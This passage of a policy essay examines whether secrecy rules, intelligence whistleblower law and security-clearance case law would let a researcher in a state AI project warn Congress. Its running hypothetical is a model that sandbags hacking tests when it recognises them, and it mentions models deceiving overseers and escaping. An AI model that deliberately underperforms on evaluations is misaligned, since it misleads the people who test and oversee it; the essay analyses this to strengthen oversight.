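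In this case the secrecy did not last. On 2 December the NSA and technology companies announced that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than believed, and three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. It is defensible to delay disclosure while people prepare to replace a weak cipher. But officials and executives chose when to end the delay, and a researcher who thought they were waiting too long could have done little to change the date.

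### What a state project would probably classify

Officials could classify a centralised project's information under the existing order, without the born-secret rule, because the information would be produced by or for the government. No agency has published a classification guide for frontier AI, so the ratings in this table are inferred from the order's eight subjects and what agencies already keep secret.

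| Material | Likelihood of classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Almost certain | A thief who copies them has the whole model |
| New training methods | Almost certain | A rival could use them to catch up |
| Capability tests | Very likely | The scores show what the government can do and what it cannot |
| Evidence that a model deceives its overseers | Likely | An enemy might exploit the flaw, and the evidence often reveals capabilities too |
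| Accident reports | Likely, at least in part | They describe secret systems and their weaknesses |
| Staffing of safety teams | Uncertain | Headcounts reveal little, but intelligence agencies often hide them |

Weights might also be secret because a model was trained on classified material. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, which relays reporting from MIT Technology Review, says the Pentagon has discussed secure facilities where companies could train military versions of their models on such material. Surveillance reports or battlefield assessments could then become embedded in a model. Anyone who wanted to release a transcript of such a model lying to its user would first have to check that the transcript contained no classified intelligence.

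The government already treats some capability testing as secret. Besides the classified cyber benchmark, the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) allows nondisclosure and "insider-risk" requirements when developers give agencies early access to their models. The White House memorandum that followed calls for standard testing methods "at appropriate classification levels", with publication where appropriate. Conner reports in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the testing framework the White House declined to publish in August was still unpublished in October. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models without the public knowing. The public has not learned what dangers, if any, those models posed.

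It is harder to say whether evidence of deception could be classified. A paper showing that language models in general behave differently when they recognise a test might count as basic research. The same finding about one named military model would describe a vulnerability in a system relating to national security. The general paper would be far less useful as a warning, because readers could not tell whether the government's model had the problem.

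In 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians on board sued the government. The air force refused to hand over the accident report, saying it would endanger national security, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. In 2000 a victim's daughter found a declassified copy, which described poor maintenance and crew errors and gave little detail about the equipment. A federal appeals court refused to reopen the case because it did not think the air force's original claim had been a fraud. The air force was using a privilege to withhold evidence in court, which is legally separate from classification, but officials have the same incentive to use either one to hide mistakes.

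The sandbagging result would almost certainly be secret. The classification guide would cover the original scores, and the reworded tasks and higher scores would carry the same marking. If the researcher challenged the classification, reviewers could reject the challenge in good faith, because an enemy would like to know both how well the model hacks and that its testers may be misjudging it. But the order requires officials to mark each portion of a document separately, so a report on the dispute might contain a few unclassified paragraphs. These might reveal that staff had disagreed about a test, but not which test, which model or why it mattered.

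The researcher could probably still say something like "I left because I no longer trust the project's safety testing". Such a statement can still matter, since Coxon's resignation letter drew a huge audience without revealing confidential information. But Coxon's readers could compare the letter with what they already knew about Anthropic, its published research and its rivals. If the researcher left a secret project, readers would have to take their word for almost everything, and officials could reply that they had seen evidence the public had not.

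So the first premise is close to right for a centralised project. Almost all the specific evidence would be secret, though researchers could still share general opinions and perhaps some facts about staffing. The premise is much weaker where agencies only test a company's models.

### Agreements that last for life

Before anyone sees classified information, they must sign a nondisclosure agreement. The standard federal form applies during the job and "at all times thereafter", so it still binds people after they resign. The forms include a clause preserving lawful reports to Congress and inspectors general, but signers may not disclose classified information to the public.

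Many intelligence staff, and others with access to intelligence secrets, also agree to prepublication review. They must submit what they write about their work to the government before showing it to a publisher or anyone else without clearance. The duty usually covers books, articles, speeches and online posts, and it applies even if the writer is sure they contain nothing classified.

The Supreme Court upheld this system in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the chaotic American evacuation of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. The court still ruled against Snepp, six to three and without hearing oral argument, and gave the government all his profits from the book because he had breached a position of trust. The ruling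 matters for AI researchers because the government did not have to show that Snepp had revealed a secret, only that he had skipped the review.

The government has narrower power over the text itself. In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), a federal appeals court held that the CIA could not censor unclassified material in former employees' writing, and that judges should check whether its deletions were justified. But a lawsuit to restore deleted text may take months or years, and by then a warning about a training run due to finish next week could be useless.

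In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), five former officials argued that the prepublication review systems at four agencies were so vague and slow that they violated the First Amendment. One of the five, Mark Fallon, had waited more than seven months for the review of a book about the torture of prisoners, and reviewers had demanded over a hundred deletions. The Fourth Circuit appeals court held that *Snepp* required only that the restrictions be reasonable, and found that they were. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

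If Coxon had resigned from a state project that gave access to intelligence secrets, the letter would have needed approval before Coxon posted it on X. Reviewers might have approved all of it, since opinions are not classified, but the agency Coxon was criticising would have read it first and had some control over when it appeared. By posting it without approval, Coxon could have lost a security clearance and any money the letter earned, and could have been prosecuted for any classified detail in it.

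### How compartments divide the evidence

Clearances and agreements let a person into the project, but the need-to-know rule limits what they see there, and special access programmes limit it further. Only a few senior officials can create such a programme, including the secretaries of defence and energy and the director of national intelligence, and they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules are not enough. They are expected to keep the number of people with access reasonably small. Some programmes are "unacknowledged", meaning the government does not admit they exist, and a member cannot ask a colleague whether they belong to it too.

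Compartmentalization can weaken a warning before anyone tries to send it. For example, an evaluation researcher might see a jump in scores, while an interpretability team, which studies a model's internal workings, sees activity that looks like the model recognizing a test. An engineer in a third compartment might notice that the model performs unusually well in real operations. Each of them knows about only their own observation, which has an innocent explanation.

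Suppose each of the three employees starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the model is sandbagging, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that each observation is three times as likely if the model is sandbagging as if it is not. An employee who knows of one observation should then move to odds of 3 to 9, or 25%. An employee who knows of all three should multiply the original odds by 27, if the observations are independent, and reach 27 to 9, or 75%. A sensible employee might go back to work at 25% but should be trying to stop the training run at 75%.

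The numbers are invented, and real observations of the same model are rarely independent, so the true difference might be smaller. The project's director should also be able to see all the compartments, but this helps only if the director wants to combine what they contain. A researcher who tried to do so without permission would look much like a spy. Officials may classify even a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that the separate facts do not.

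A secret project can choose to share more among its own staff. At Los Alamos, J. Robert Oppenheimer held regular colloquia where scientists from different divisions discussed the whole problem, though the army preferred to keep them apart. He argued that the work would go faster, and managers of an AI project would find the same argument appealing. Although the colloquia helped people build the bomb, they did not help anyone outside the project judge it.

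### The case for secrecy

Secrecy is meant to prevent the theft of models and methods, which is a serious risk. A trained model is a file, and a foreign service that copied it would get the result of enormous spending for free. Methods are even easier to steal, because a researcher can explain the main idea in a conversation. *Situational Awareness* reports one security expert's estimate that China could probably steal the weights of a company's most advanced model if this were its top priority, even after a crash programme to improve the company's security. Getting the chance of theft below 10% would take something close to a government project. *Situational Awareness* recommends measures including data centres cut off from the internet, intense vetting, constant monitoring, and secure rooms for all research staff.

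A researcher who cares about catastrophic risk also has good reasons to want the weights and methods kept secret. An American project that is a year or two ahead has time to stop and investigate a strange test result, but if a rival has stolen its work and is only a month behind, the managers in the running example have a much better excuse for carrying on. Isolating the computers would also make it harder for a misaligned model to escape. Publishing the weights and methods could therefore increase the danger, even if the person who did it meant to improve safety.

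Some of the evidence of poor security at private laboratories comes from whistleblowers. *America's Superintelligence Project* reports that, between 2022 and 2024, insiders told its investigators that foreign states were regularly stealing leading models' weights and that executives at some laboratories had shut down calls for better protection. One former researcher said that companies were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. The sources are anonymous, and readers cannot check the claims about theft. But if the claims are accurate, the companies' secrecy was hiding a danger from national-security officials, and a state project would remove at least that barrier.

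The government would guard secrets better than a start-up, but not perfectly. *Situational Awareness* lists the theft by foreign spies of 22 million security clearance files from the government's own computers. Information can also stay classified after the reason for secrecy has passed. Geo News cites estimates that China's models are 90 days behind American ones, whereas the default classification period is 10 years. Weights may need long protection, but a test result from a model that the project has already replaced probably does not, and the order lets officials set an earlier release date.

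The security case for secrecy is much stronger for some material than for the rest. Disclosing that a model scores worse when it recognises a test would not let anyone rebuild the model. But outsiders would need to see the tasks, scores and transcripts to be convinced, and those reveal more. Officials could publish a summary and let cleared experts check the rest, but the current rules do not require them to.

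In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed fellow scientists to stop publishing their work on nuclear fission, so that Nazi Germany could not use it, and eventually they agreed. In July 1945 Szilard and about seventy colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused publicly stated surrender terms. The petition contained moral and political arguments and no bomb designs. Truman probably never saw it, and when Szilard tried to publish it after the war, the army classified it as secret.

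## The lawful route to Congress under the 1998 Act

Scientists on the bomb project had no established way to bring a secret complaint to Congress, so Szilard's petition went up through the army, where officials could hold it. Staff of the US intelligence agencies have had a formal route to Congress since October 1998, when the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act (ICWPA) became law. As written, the Act is wider than the argument's second premise suggests, because the "urgent concerns" it accepts include serious problems that break no law. But a state project might fall outside the Act, and since 2019 officials have twice held back complaints that an inspector general had classed as urgent concerns.

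### Why Congress passed the Act

In the 1990s, intelligence staff who knew about secret wrongdoing could ask their managers for permission to tell Congress, or go to the intelligence committees without it. Few did either. Members and staff of the House Intelligence Committee asked junior and mid-level officers why, and the committee reported their answers in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998* (1998), its report on the bill that followed. Some officers feared reprisals whether or not they had permission, and many did not want to "break ranks" by taking a problem outside their agency. They wanted a recognised channel inside the agency that would protect their careers and the secrets. Inspectors general already worked inside the agencies, so the committee's chairman, Porter Goss, built a bill around them.

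The bill was also meant to settle a constitutional dispute. In November 1996 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch legal opinions, asserted that the president must have final control over national security information. In its view, Congress could not give lower-ranking officials a right to pass such information to its members without permission. The Senate disagreed and in March 1998 voted 93 to 1 for a bill affirming that staff could take classified evidence of wrongdoing to Congress, which the administration threatened to veto. Goss's committee also rejected the Justice Department's theory, but looked for a procedure that the president would sign into law.

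Goss's original bill recognised a "holdback" power, which would have let an agency head block a disclosure to Congress in exceptional cases. Administration witnesses called this power a constitutional necessity, while others called it a surrender of Congress's rights. The committee deleted the provision, and agency heads worried about an especially sensitive secret were supposed to talk to the committee instead. President Clinton signed the Act but said it did not limit his constitutional authority to control what classified information went to Congress.

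The committee kept a smaller safeguard, which requires an employee who wants to approach the committees directly to first get directions from the agency head on how to do so securely. Congress set no deadline for giving those directions, and in 2025 the lack of a deadline had much the same effect as the holdback power the committee had removed.

### How a complaint reaches the committees

The Act covers staff of the intelligence community, a legal term for 18 agencies and offices that include the CIA, the NSA and the intelligence branches of the armed forces. It also covers people on loan to them and employees of their contractors. Since December 2024 it has also covered former staff whose complaints concern their time in the job, so a researcher who had resigned could still file.

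Where to file depends on the employer. According to the U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*, staff of the NSA and three other Pentagon intelligence agencies may go to the Pentagon's inspector general, and FBI staff to the Justice Department's. The CIA has its own. Anyone in the intelligence community may instead go to a community-wide inspector general, who works within the office of the director of national intelligence. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* sets out that official's procedure:

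1. The employee files a complaint in writing and confirms an intention to report it to Congress.
2. Within 14 days of that confirmation, the inspector general decides whether the complaint appears credible, and sends the decision and the complaint to the director of national intelligence.
3. Within 7 days, the director forwards everything to the intelligence committees, with any comments.

A credible complaint should therefore reach Congress in three weeks. The 1998 House bill would have given inspectors general 60 days for the second step alone.

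If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or passes it on inaccurately, the employee may contact the committees directly. The employee must first send the director, through the inspector general, a statement of the complaint and notice of the plan to contact Congress, and must then obtain and follow the director's security directions. The inspector general must report each step to the employee within three days. No court may review what the inspector general or the director does under the procedure.

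Employees do not need permission to tell a member or staffer of either committee that they have filed a complaint and when they filed it. They cannot reveal its contents this way, but the committee then knows to ask about it.

The law also lets inspectors general obtain information across compartments. An agency cannot refuse them a document merely because it is highly classified or belongs to a restricted programme. Since December 2024, employees have been authorised to give an inspector general classified information even if they were not cleared to see it, as long as they follow the security rules for handing it over. An inspector general could therefore collect the scores, the interpretability result and the engineer's observation, which a project's compartments would keep separate.

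Getting the documents is harder in practice. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026), which covers October 2025 to March 2026, cites "substantive delays" in obtaining information. The office has no technical access to most records outside the director's own organisation. It often has to request them from people who work closely with, or even for, the subjects of an inquiry, which creates chances to hide evidence. In the sandbagging case, the office might have to ask the managers for the test logs.

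### Whether the Act would cover a state project

Because the Act covers only the intelligence community, the researcher's access to it depends on where the government puts the project.

| Where the researcher works | Can the researcher use the Act? |
|---|---|
| The NSA, or a company under contract to it | Yes, for problems with an intelligence activity |
| An Energy Department laboratory, outside the department's intelligence office | Probably not |
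| A military AI office outside the intelligence agencies | Probably not |
| A new AI agency | Only if Congress or the president makes it part of the intelligence community |
| A private company with no intelligence contract | No |

This limit has already stopped a complaint. The semiannual report describes an employee who accused a defence contractor of using Top Secret information to make supposedly unclassified products and of selling them to foreign militaries. The inspector general made no finding on whether this was an urgent concern, because the employer was neither part of the intelligence community nor a contractor to it. The office passed the complaint to the Pentagon's inspector general and two law enforcement agencies.

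The Energy Department would be a natural place for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, since it owns Los Alamos and the other nuclear weapons laboratories. Most of the project's staff would then have to rely on general whistleblower laws, which deal mainly with reprisal and set no timetable for getting a classified complaint to Congress. A president could fix this by designating the project as part of the intelligence community, but would not be required to.

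### What counts as an urgent concern

The definition has three parts. The first covers a "serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or Executive order, or deficiency" that relates to the funding, administration or operation of a federal intelligence activity and is a matter of national security. It excludes "a difference of opinion concerning public policy matters".

The Act covers violations of law as well as serious problems or deficiencies that involve no rule-breaking. In this respect it is broader than California's general whistleblower statute, so moving AI work into an intelligence agency could widen what some staff may lawfully report.

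The second part covers lying to Congress, or wilfully withholding information from it, about an important fact concerning an intelligence activity. The third covers taking or threatening reprisals against someone for reporting an urgent concern.

Congress did not define "intelligence activity" in this part of the law. The phrase received little public attention until 2019, when the Justice Department used it to keep a complaint about the president from the intelligence committees.

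### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

On 12 August 2019, an intelligence employee filed a complaint with Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community. The employee alleged that President Trump, in a phone call on 25 July, had pressed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. The employee had not heard the call and relied on what White House officials had said about it.

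Atkinson took the full 14 days. On 26 August he sent the complaint to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, with a finding that it was an urgent concern and appeared credible. Maguire had until 2 September to forward it to Congress. He consulted the Justice Department, and its Office of Legal Counsel answered on 3 September in *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019).

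The opinion concluded that Maguire did not have to forward the complaint. Atkinson had reasoned that the director is responsible for protecting the country against foreign interference in elections. The lawyers replied that an inspector general's job is to "watch the watchers", meaning the intelligence agencies, not to investigate the threats those agencies study. They read "intelligence activity" as intelligence-gathering, counter-intelligence and operations that the agencies carry out under the director. The president does not belong to the intelligence community, and a diplomatic call is not an intelligence operation. Each step in the procedure requires an urgent concern, so on this reading the seven-day deadline did not apply.

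On 9 September Atkinson told the House committee that a complaint existed, but not what it concerned (Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2019). He added that Maguire had departed from past practice, in which the director had always let a complaint go to the committees even when the inspector general decided it was not an urgent concern.

The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (2019) reported in a second letter, on 17 September, that he and Maguire had reached an impasse. Maguire would not let him disclose even the complaint's general subject, and showed no intention of telling the employee how to contact the committees. Atkinson accepted that the Justice Department's view bound him, but disagreed with it and warned of a possible "gap in the law". He could write these letters because another provision requires the inspector general to tell the committees about unresolved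 disputes with the director. Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee (2019), said two days later that without Atkinson, Congress might never have known about the complaint.

By then, newspapers were reporting that the complaint involved Trump and Ukraine. The House opened an impeachment inquiry on 24 September, and the next day the White House published its record of the call and let members of Congress read the complaint. Members had waited more than six weeks for it, twice as long as the statute allows.

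In October the council that represents federal inspectors general rejected the Justice Department's opinion, according to Government Executive's *IGs Unite Against Justice Legal Opinion* (2019). The council argued that the opinion undermined Atkinson's independence. The department did not withdraw the opinion. Trump fired Atkinson the following April.

In April 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, in *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used By Congress To Impeach President Trump*, accused Atkinson of advancing a political narrative. It pointed out that he had interviewed only four people, none with first-hand knowledge of the call, and that the employee had not told investigators about an earlier contact with the committee's staff. It is fair to criticize the employee for concealing that contact. But the law gave Atkinson two weeks to decide whether the complaint appeared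 credible, and the White House's own record of the call later showed Trump asking Zelensky to look into Biden. The House and the Senate reached opposite results on the separate question of whether the request was an abuse of power.

### How Congress changed the Act afterwards

Congress first changed the law to give inspectors general "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide whether a complaint is an urgent concern. The change came in the intelligence authorisation law for fiscal year 2022, which took effect in March 2022. In *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, DeVine (2024) considers that this resolved the uncertainty the Ukraine complaint had exposed.

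The next year's law changed the definition of an urgent concern, which no longer has to involve classified information. A complaint to the community-wide inspector general can now concern any federal intelligence activity, not only one under the director's authority. In December 2024 Congress made the changes for former staff and uncleared disclosures, required complaints to be in writing, and set the 14-day period to begin when the employee confirms the intention to go to Congress. The statute's text as of November 2026 lists no later amendment.

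If the Ukraine complaint arrived today, the Justice Department would have to claim that the statute is unconstitutional to overrule the inspector general's finding, because it could no longer do so by reading the statute differently. The department kept that option open in a footnote to its 2019 opinion, where it noted its longstanding objections to laws that make officials disclose classified information to Congress.

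Sole authority also makes it harder to challenge an inspector general who rejects a complaint. An employee can go directly to the committees if the inspector general finds the complaint not credible, but according to the flow chart in the semiannual report, the procedure ends if the complaint does not meet the definition of an urgent concern. Atkinson described an older practice of sending such complaints to Congress anyway, which seems to have lapsed. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the community-wide office received seven complaints under the Act and forwarded none. It found that three were not urgent concerns and that two came from people with no right to use the procedure. One employee withdrew a complaint, and one case was still open.

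Seven complaints is a small number for an office that oversees about 120,000 people, although some staff will have filed with other inspectors general. Several of the rejections look reasonable from the published summaries. One complaint was about how an agency handled an individual employment case. But a committee that receives none of the complaints cannot check whether the inspector general was right to reject them.

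### The sandbagging result as an urgent concern

Suppose the researcher who reworded the hacking tasks works on a state project inside the NSA. The complaint would first have to concern an intelligence activity. The 2019 opinion cited Executive Order 12333, which sets out the intelligence agencies' duties and defines their "intelligence activities" as whatever the order authorises them to do. The order also lets agencies research and develop technical systems for their missions, so training a model to break into foreign networks would clearly count as an intelligence activity.

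Training a general-purpose model less clearly counts as intelligence work, because most of the model's uses would be unrelated to intelligence. A lawyer for the project could also argue that NSA staff who test companies' models under this year's executive order are not doing intelligence work. The inspector general would have the final word, but might find the Justice Department's narrow reading persuasive. The same training run at an Energy Department laboratory would be even less likely to qualify, although a model that escaped and damaged hospital computers would do the same harm whichever agency had trained it.

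The Act's exclusion of disagreements about public policy would cause a different difficulty. Whether a model is deliberately failing its tests is a question of fact, which the Act does not exclude. But the managers have also judged that the risk is worth taking because a rival state is close behind, and that does look like policy. Whether the complaint is accepted could therefore depend on how the researcher words it. A complaint that the project should stop training would risk rejection as a policy disagreement, while a complaint that the project is relying on a test that its own results suggest does not work would describe a deficiency in how it operates.

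The researcher would still have to show that the deficiency is serious. One complaint in the semiannual report accused intelligence staff of abusing their authority. The inspector general rejected it because it rested mostly on speculation about motives, with no documents, policy violations or witnesses to support it. The researcher has stronger evidence, because anyone can compare the two sets of scores. But there may be no policy violation unless the project has a written rule, such as one requiring staff to investigate signs of sandbagging before training continues.

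In that abuse-of-authority case, the inspector general's office later received evidence that had not been available during the 14-day review. Evidence for a sandbagging complaint could easily arrive too late as well. A good way to check for hidden ability is to retrain a copy of the model on similar tasks and see how quickly its scores rise, but this could take weeks, and an inspector general would need the project's computers and probably its engineers. The House committee wanted inspectors general to have only a limited power to judge credibility, so two sets of scores should be enough for a complaint to "appear" credible, though a cautious inspector general might wait for more evidence.

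The researcher could have a stronger case under the part of the definition about misleading Congress. If managers told the intelligence committees that the model was bad at hacking and deliberately left out the reworded tasks, they may have withheld an important fact. An inspector general is much better equipped to judge whether managers were honest than to settle a technical argument. But briefings to the committees are usually secret, so the researcher might not know what the managers said.

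A carefully worded complaint from an NSA researcher would thus have a reasonable chance of qualifying, and a better one than the second premise implies. But the Act only provides a way to send information to Congress. It does not pause the work while officials consider the complaint, and a training run could finish within the three weeks the procedure allows.

### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

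The best-documented delay since the amendments concerns Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence. An intelligence employee alleged that, for political reasons, officials had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report and an agency's lawyers had failed to tell the Justice Department about a possible crime. CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals* reported that the underlying intelligence was an NSA intercept in which two foreigners discussed someone close to Trump.

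Most of the dates below come from a letter to Gabbard's office from Whistleblower Aid (2026), whose lawyers represent the employee. The letter is a partisan source, but it quotes the inspector general's letters for the key events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2025 | The employee completes the complaint to Tamara Johnson, the acting community-wide inspector general |
| 4 June | Johnson finds that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but cannot tell whether they appear credible |
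| 6 June | The employee gives notice of a plan to contact the committees, and Johnson's office asks Gabbard's office for security directions |
| 9 June | After receiving new evidence, Johnson finds that the first allegation does not appear credible, and remains undecided about the second |
| From June | The inspector general's office repeats its request at least monthly, without success |
| 21 November | The employee's lawyers write to Gabbard to ask for directions |
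| 2 February 2026 | Christopher Fox, the new inspector general, makes the complaint available to eight congressional leaders |
| 24 February | Two senior Democrats write that the employee still has no directions |

The leaders saw the complaint 257 days after the employee finished filing it, and they had to read it and hand it back without taking notes. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and replaced it with a successor in less than 257 days.

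Gabbard's office had several defences. Fox called the intelligence report the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent concern complaint, and wrote that the agency behind it would normally share it only in oral briefings to the same eight leaders. Gabbard's general counsel blamed the employee for putting such material in the intake form, which the employee's lawyers deny. The general counsel also correctly pointed out that the law sets no deadline for security directions. Gabbard claimed that her previous acting general counsel had never told her about the request. The complaint itself may also have been weak. Johnson had doubted half of it, and Fox wrote that he would not have classed it as an urgent concern, though he respected Johnson's decision.

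None of this explains eight months of silence. The Act gives employees a direct route to Congress for complaints that an inspector general does not find credible, and Fox confirmed that Johnson's second finding did not affect this employee's right to use that route. The lawyers say that nobody told the employee about the finding until February, although the law requires notice within three days. The director could leave the request unanswered even though the complaint concerned her own conduct. In other agencies, a head with a conflict of interest must return a complaint so that it can go to the director, but the provisions for the community-wide inspector general contain no such rule.

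According to *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, the leaders read a heavily redacted copy of the complaint. When they asked for the intelligence report behind it, Gabbard's office refused, citing executive privilege, which protects a president's confidential deliberations. Warner and Rep. Jim Himes called this unprecedented.

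In a state AI project, officials could give similar reasons. Model transcripts and capability scores would sit in restricted compartments. Officials would have real difficulty working out how to show them safely to Congress, and could also use that difficulty as an excuse. The employee's lawyers threatened to sue for the directions, but the ban on judicial review covers any "action" by the director. They would have had to persuade a judge that the ban does not cover a failure to act.

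In both 2019 and 2026, a complaint reached Congress only after outsiders learned of it. Atkinson alerted the House committee to the Ukraine complaint by letter, and CBS News notes that Fox shared the complaint about Gabbard shortly after an article in the *Wall Street Journal*. A researcher in a state project would therefore be wise to tell a committee member about the filing the same day.

### The dismissals of inspectors general

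On 24 January 2025, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general with immediate effect. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons. Eight of them sued. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate anyone, partly because Trump could give proper notice and fire them again a month later.

Most of the inspectors general Trump fired had no role in the Act's procedure. The important exception was Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general, who handled urgent concern complaints from the NSA. Trump also fired the Energy Department's inspector general, who would have overseen an AI project at the national laboratories.

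The community-wide office had only an acting head when the complaint about Gabbard arrived. That same month, Gabbard placed her adviser Dennis Kirk in the office while he continued to report to her, according to a *Washington Post* article that Whistleblower Aid quotes. Her press secretary replied that Kirk was there as part of the transition and had found "overwhelming" politicisation among the inspector general's staff. On either account, an employee deciding whether to report the director would have had reason to worry about who might read the complaint.

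These events matter more because of the 2022 amendment. Before it, the Justice Department could overrule an inspector general, so a president could stop a complaint without firing anyone. Now the inspector general alone decides which complaints qualify, so replacing that person is the surest way to control what reaches Congress. Congress has tried to limit this by requiring that any acting replacement the president chooses already work for an inspector general, and that the Senate approve a permanent one. The director can also prohibit one of the inspector general's investigations to protect vital national security interests, but must give the committees the reasons within a week.

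The Senate confirmed Fox on 7 October 2025. His biography from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence lists his previous job as senior adviser to the director, then Gabbard. He has still shown some independence. He upheld Johnson's ruling on the complaint when he could have tried to reverse it, and his letter to Congress is the main evidence that Gabbard's office ignored months of requests. But his office forwarded none of the complaints it received in his first six months, which could mean that they were weak or that he applies a strict standard. A researcher with a sandbagging result would have to hand over the evidence before learning which explanation was right.

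## Losing a clearance or a job, and which laws protect whom

A researcher who complains to an inspector general usually has to keep working for the managers named in the complaint. The argument's third premise is that those managers can end the researcher's career and the researcher can do little about it. Several laws forbid such retaliation, and some of them are strong outside the intelligence agencies. They protect less well against the loss of a security clearance, because officials who revoke one rarely have to justify the decision to a judge.

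### What a clearance is worth

Classified work requires a clearance, so an employee who loses one usually loses the job too. The loss also affects whether they can get classified work with other employers. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* requires agencies to record revocations in a shared database and to check it when someone needs a clearance.

In the 1950s William Greene, an aeronautical engineer at a private contractor, lost his clearance on evidence from witnesses he never met, then lost his job and could not find another in his field. He won in *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), but the Supreme Court explained two years later that it had ruled only that neither Congress nor the president had explicitly authorised the government's procedure. President Eisenhower responded to the ruling in 1960 with an order giving contractor staff a right to a hearing, with exceptions.

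A state project could make losing a clearance or a job worse. Today, a researcher fired by OpenAI can apply to Anthropic or Google. If one classified project did all the country's frontier AI work, a researcher without a clearance could not do that work anywhere in the United States. Some researchers may come to depend on clearances even without such a project. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) recommends faster clearances, or one-time access to secrets, for leading AI companies and researchers, so that officials can discuss foreign threats with them.

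### Why courts stay out

The leading case concerns Thomas Egan, a labourer at a naval base in Bremerton, Washington, that refitted Trident submarines. In 1983 the navy denied him a clearance because of criminal convictions and past drinking problems, and then dismissed him because his job required one. Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal.

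In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court considered the "narrow question" of whether the Merit Systems Protection Board "has authority by statute" to review the substance of a clearance decision (quoted in Fed Circuit Blog's *Department of the Navy v. Egan*). The justices held by five votes to three that it does not. The board may check whether the job required a clearance, whether the agency denied or revoked it, and whether the agency followed the proper procedure, but not whether the agency's decision was right.

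The court reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about how someone will behave, which outsiders are badly placed to make. In *Hill v. Department of Air Force* (1988), the Tenth Circuit repeated the ruling's statement that no one has a "right" to a clearance. Officials are supposed to grant one only when that is "clearly consistent" with national security, so any real doubt counts against the employee.

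Lower courts have applied *Egan* well beyond its facts. A Justice Department brief describes an appeals court that refused to consider a woman's constitutional claims because most of them in effect challenged the decision to revoke her clearance. In *Hesse v. Department of State* (2000), the Federal Circuit, which hears many appeals from the board, applied the rule to whistleblowing. Joel Hesse said the State Department had suspended his clearance because of his disclosures, and the court held that the board could not consider the claim. An agency that could not lawfully fire a whistleblower might therefore get the same result by suspending their clearance.

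Congress could change this. Fisher (2009) points out in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan* that officials cite *Egan* as proof of almost unchecked presidential power, although the case began as a dispute about what a statute meant. The Supreme Court wrote in its opinion that courts traditionally hold back "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise".

The rule also has a few gaps. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, let an FBI employee sue over security reports if he could show that colleagues had filed them for discriminatory or retaliatory reasons and knew they were false. The court treated making a report as separate from the decision that followed. But most employees cannot prove that a colleague knowingly lied. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports a more typical result from April, when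 another appeals court relied on *Egan* to reject a man's claim that his clearance had stalled in retaliation for earlier discrimination complaints.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

After the war, J. Robert Oppenheimer chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In October 1949 the committee recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman went ahead with the weapon. In December 1953, when Oppenheimer was only an occasional consultant, the commission suspended his clearance and gave him a list of charges. Nearly all of them concerned his communist friends and relatives, most of whom the army had known about when it put him in charge of Los Alamos. The last charge accused him of opposing the hydrogen bomb and slowing work on it.

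The hearing lasted about four weeks in the spring of 1954. The commission's lawyer drew on classified files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see, and the FBI had listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. The three-person panel agreed that he was loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority said that his attitude towards the hydrogen bomb raised doubts about his future role in defence work. On 29 June, a day before his consulting contract expired, the commission voted four to one to uphold the result.

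The commissioners denied that they were punishing Oppenheimer for his advice, and cited his associations and "defects" of character. They had some evidence, since he admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about a friend's approach on behalf of a Soviet contact. But the physicist Isidor Rabi told the panel that if officials no longer wanted Oppenheimer's advice, they could have stopped asking for it. By holding a hearing and publishing the transcript within weeks, the commission showed other scientists what might happen to them. In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

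Oppenheimer was a dissenter, not a whistleblower, and today's laws would probably not have protected him because they exclude policy disagreements. His case is still relevant to reprisals against whistleblowers, because someone with a long career and many acquaintances will usually have done something a security officer can criticise. An agency may therefore have a plausible reason for acting against a whistleblower as well as a bad motive.

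### Revocations in 2025 and 2026

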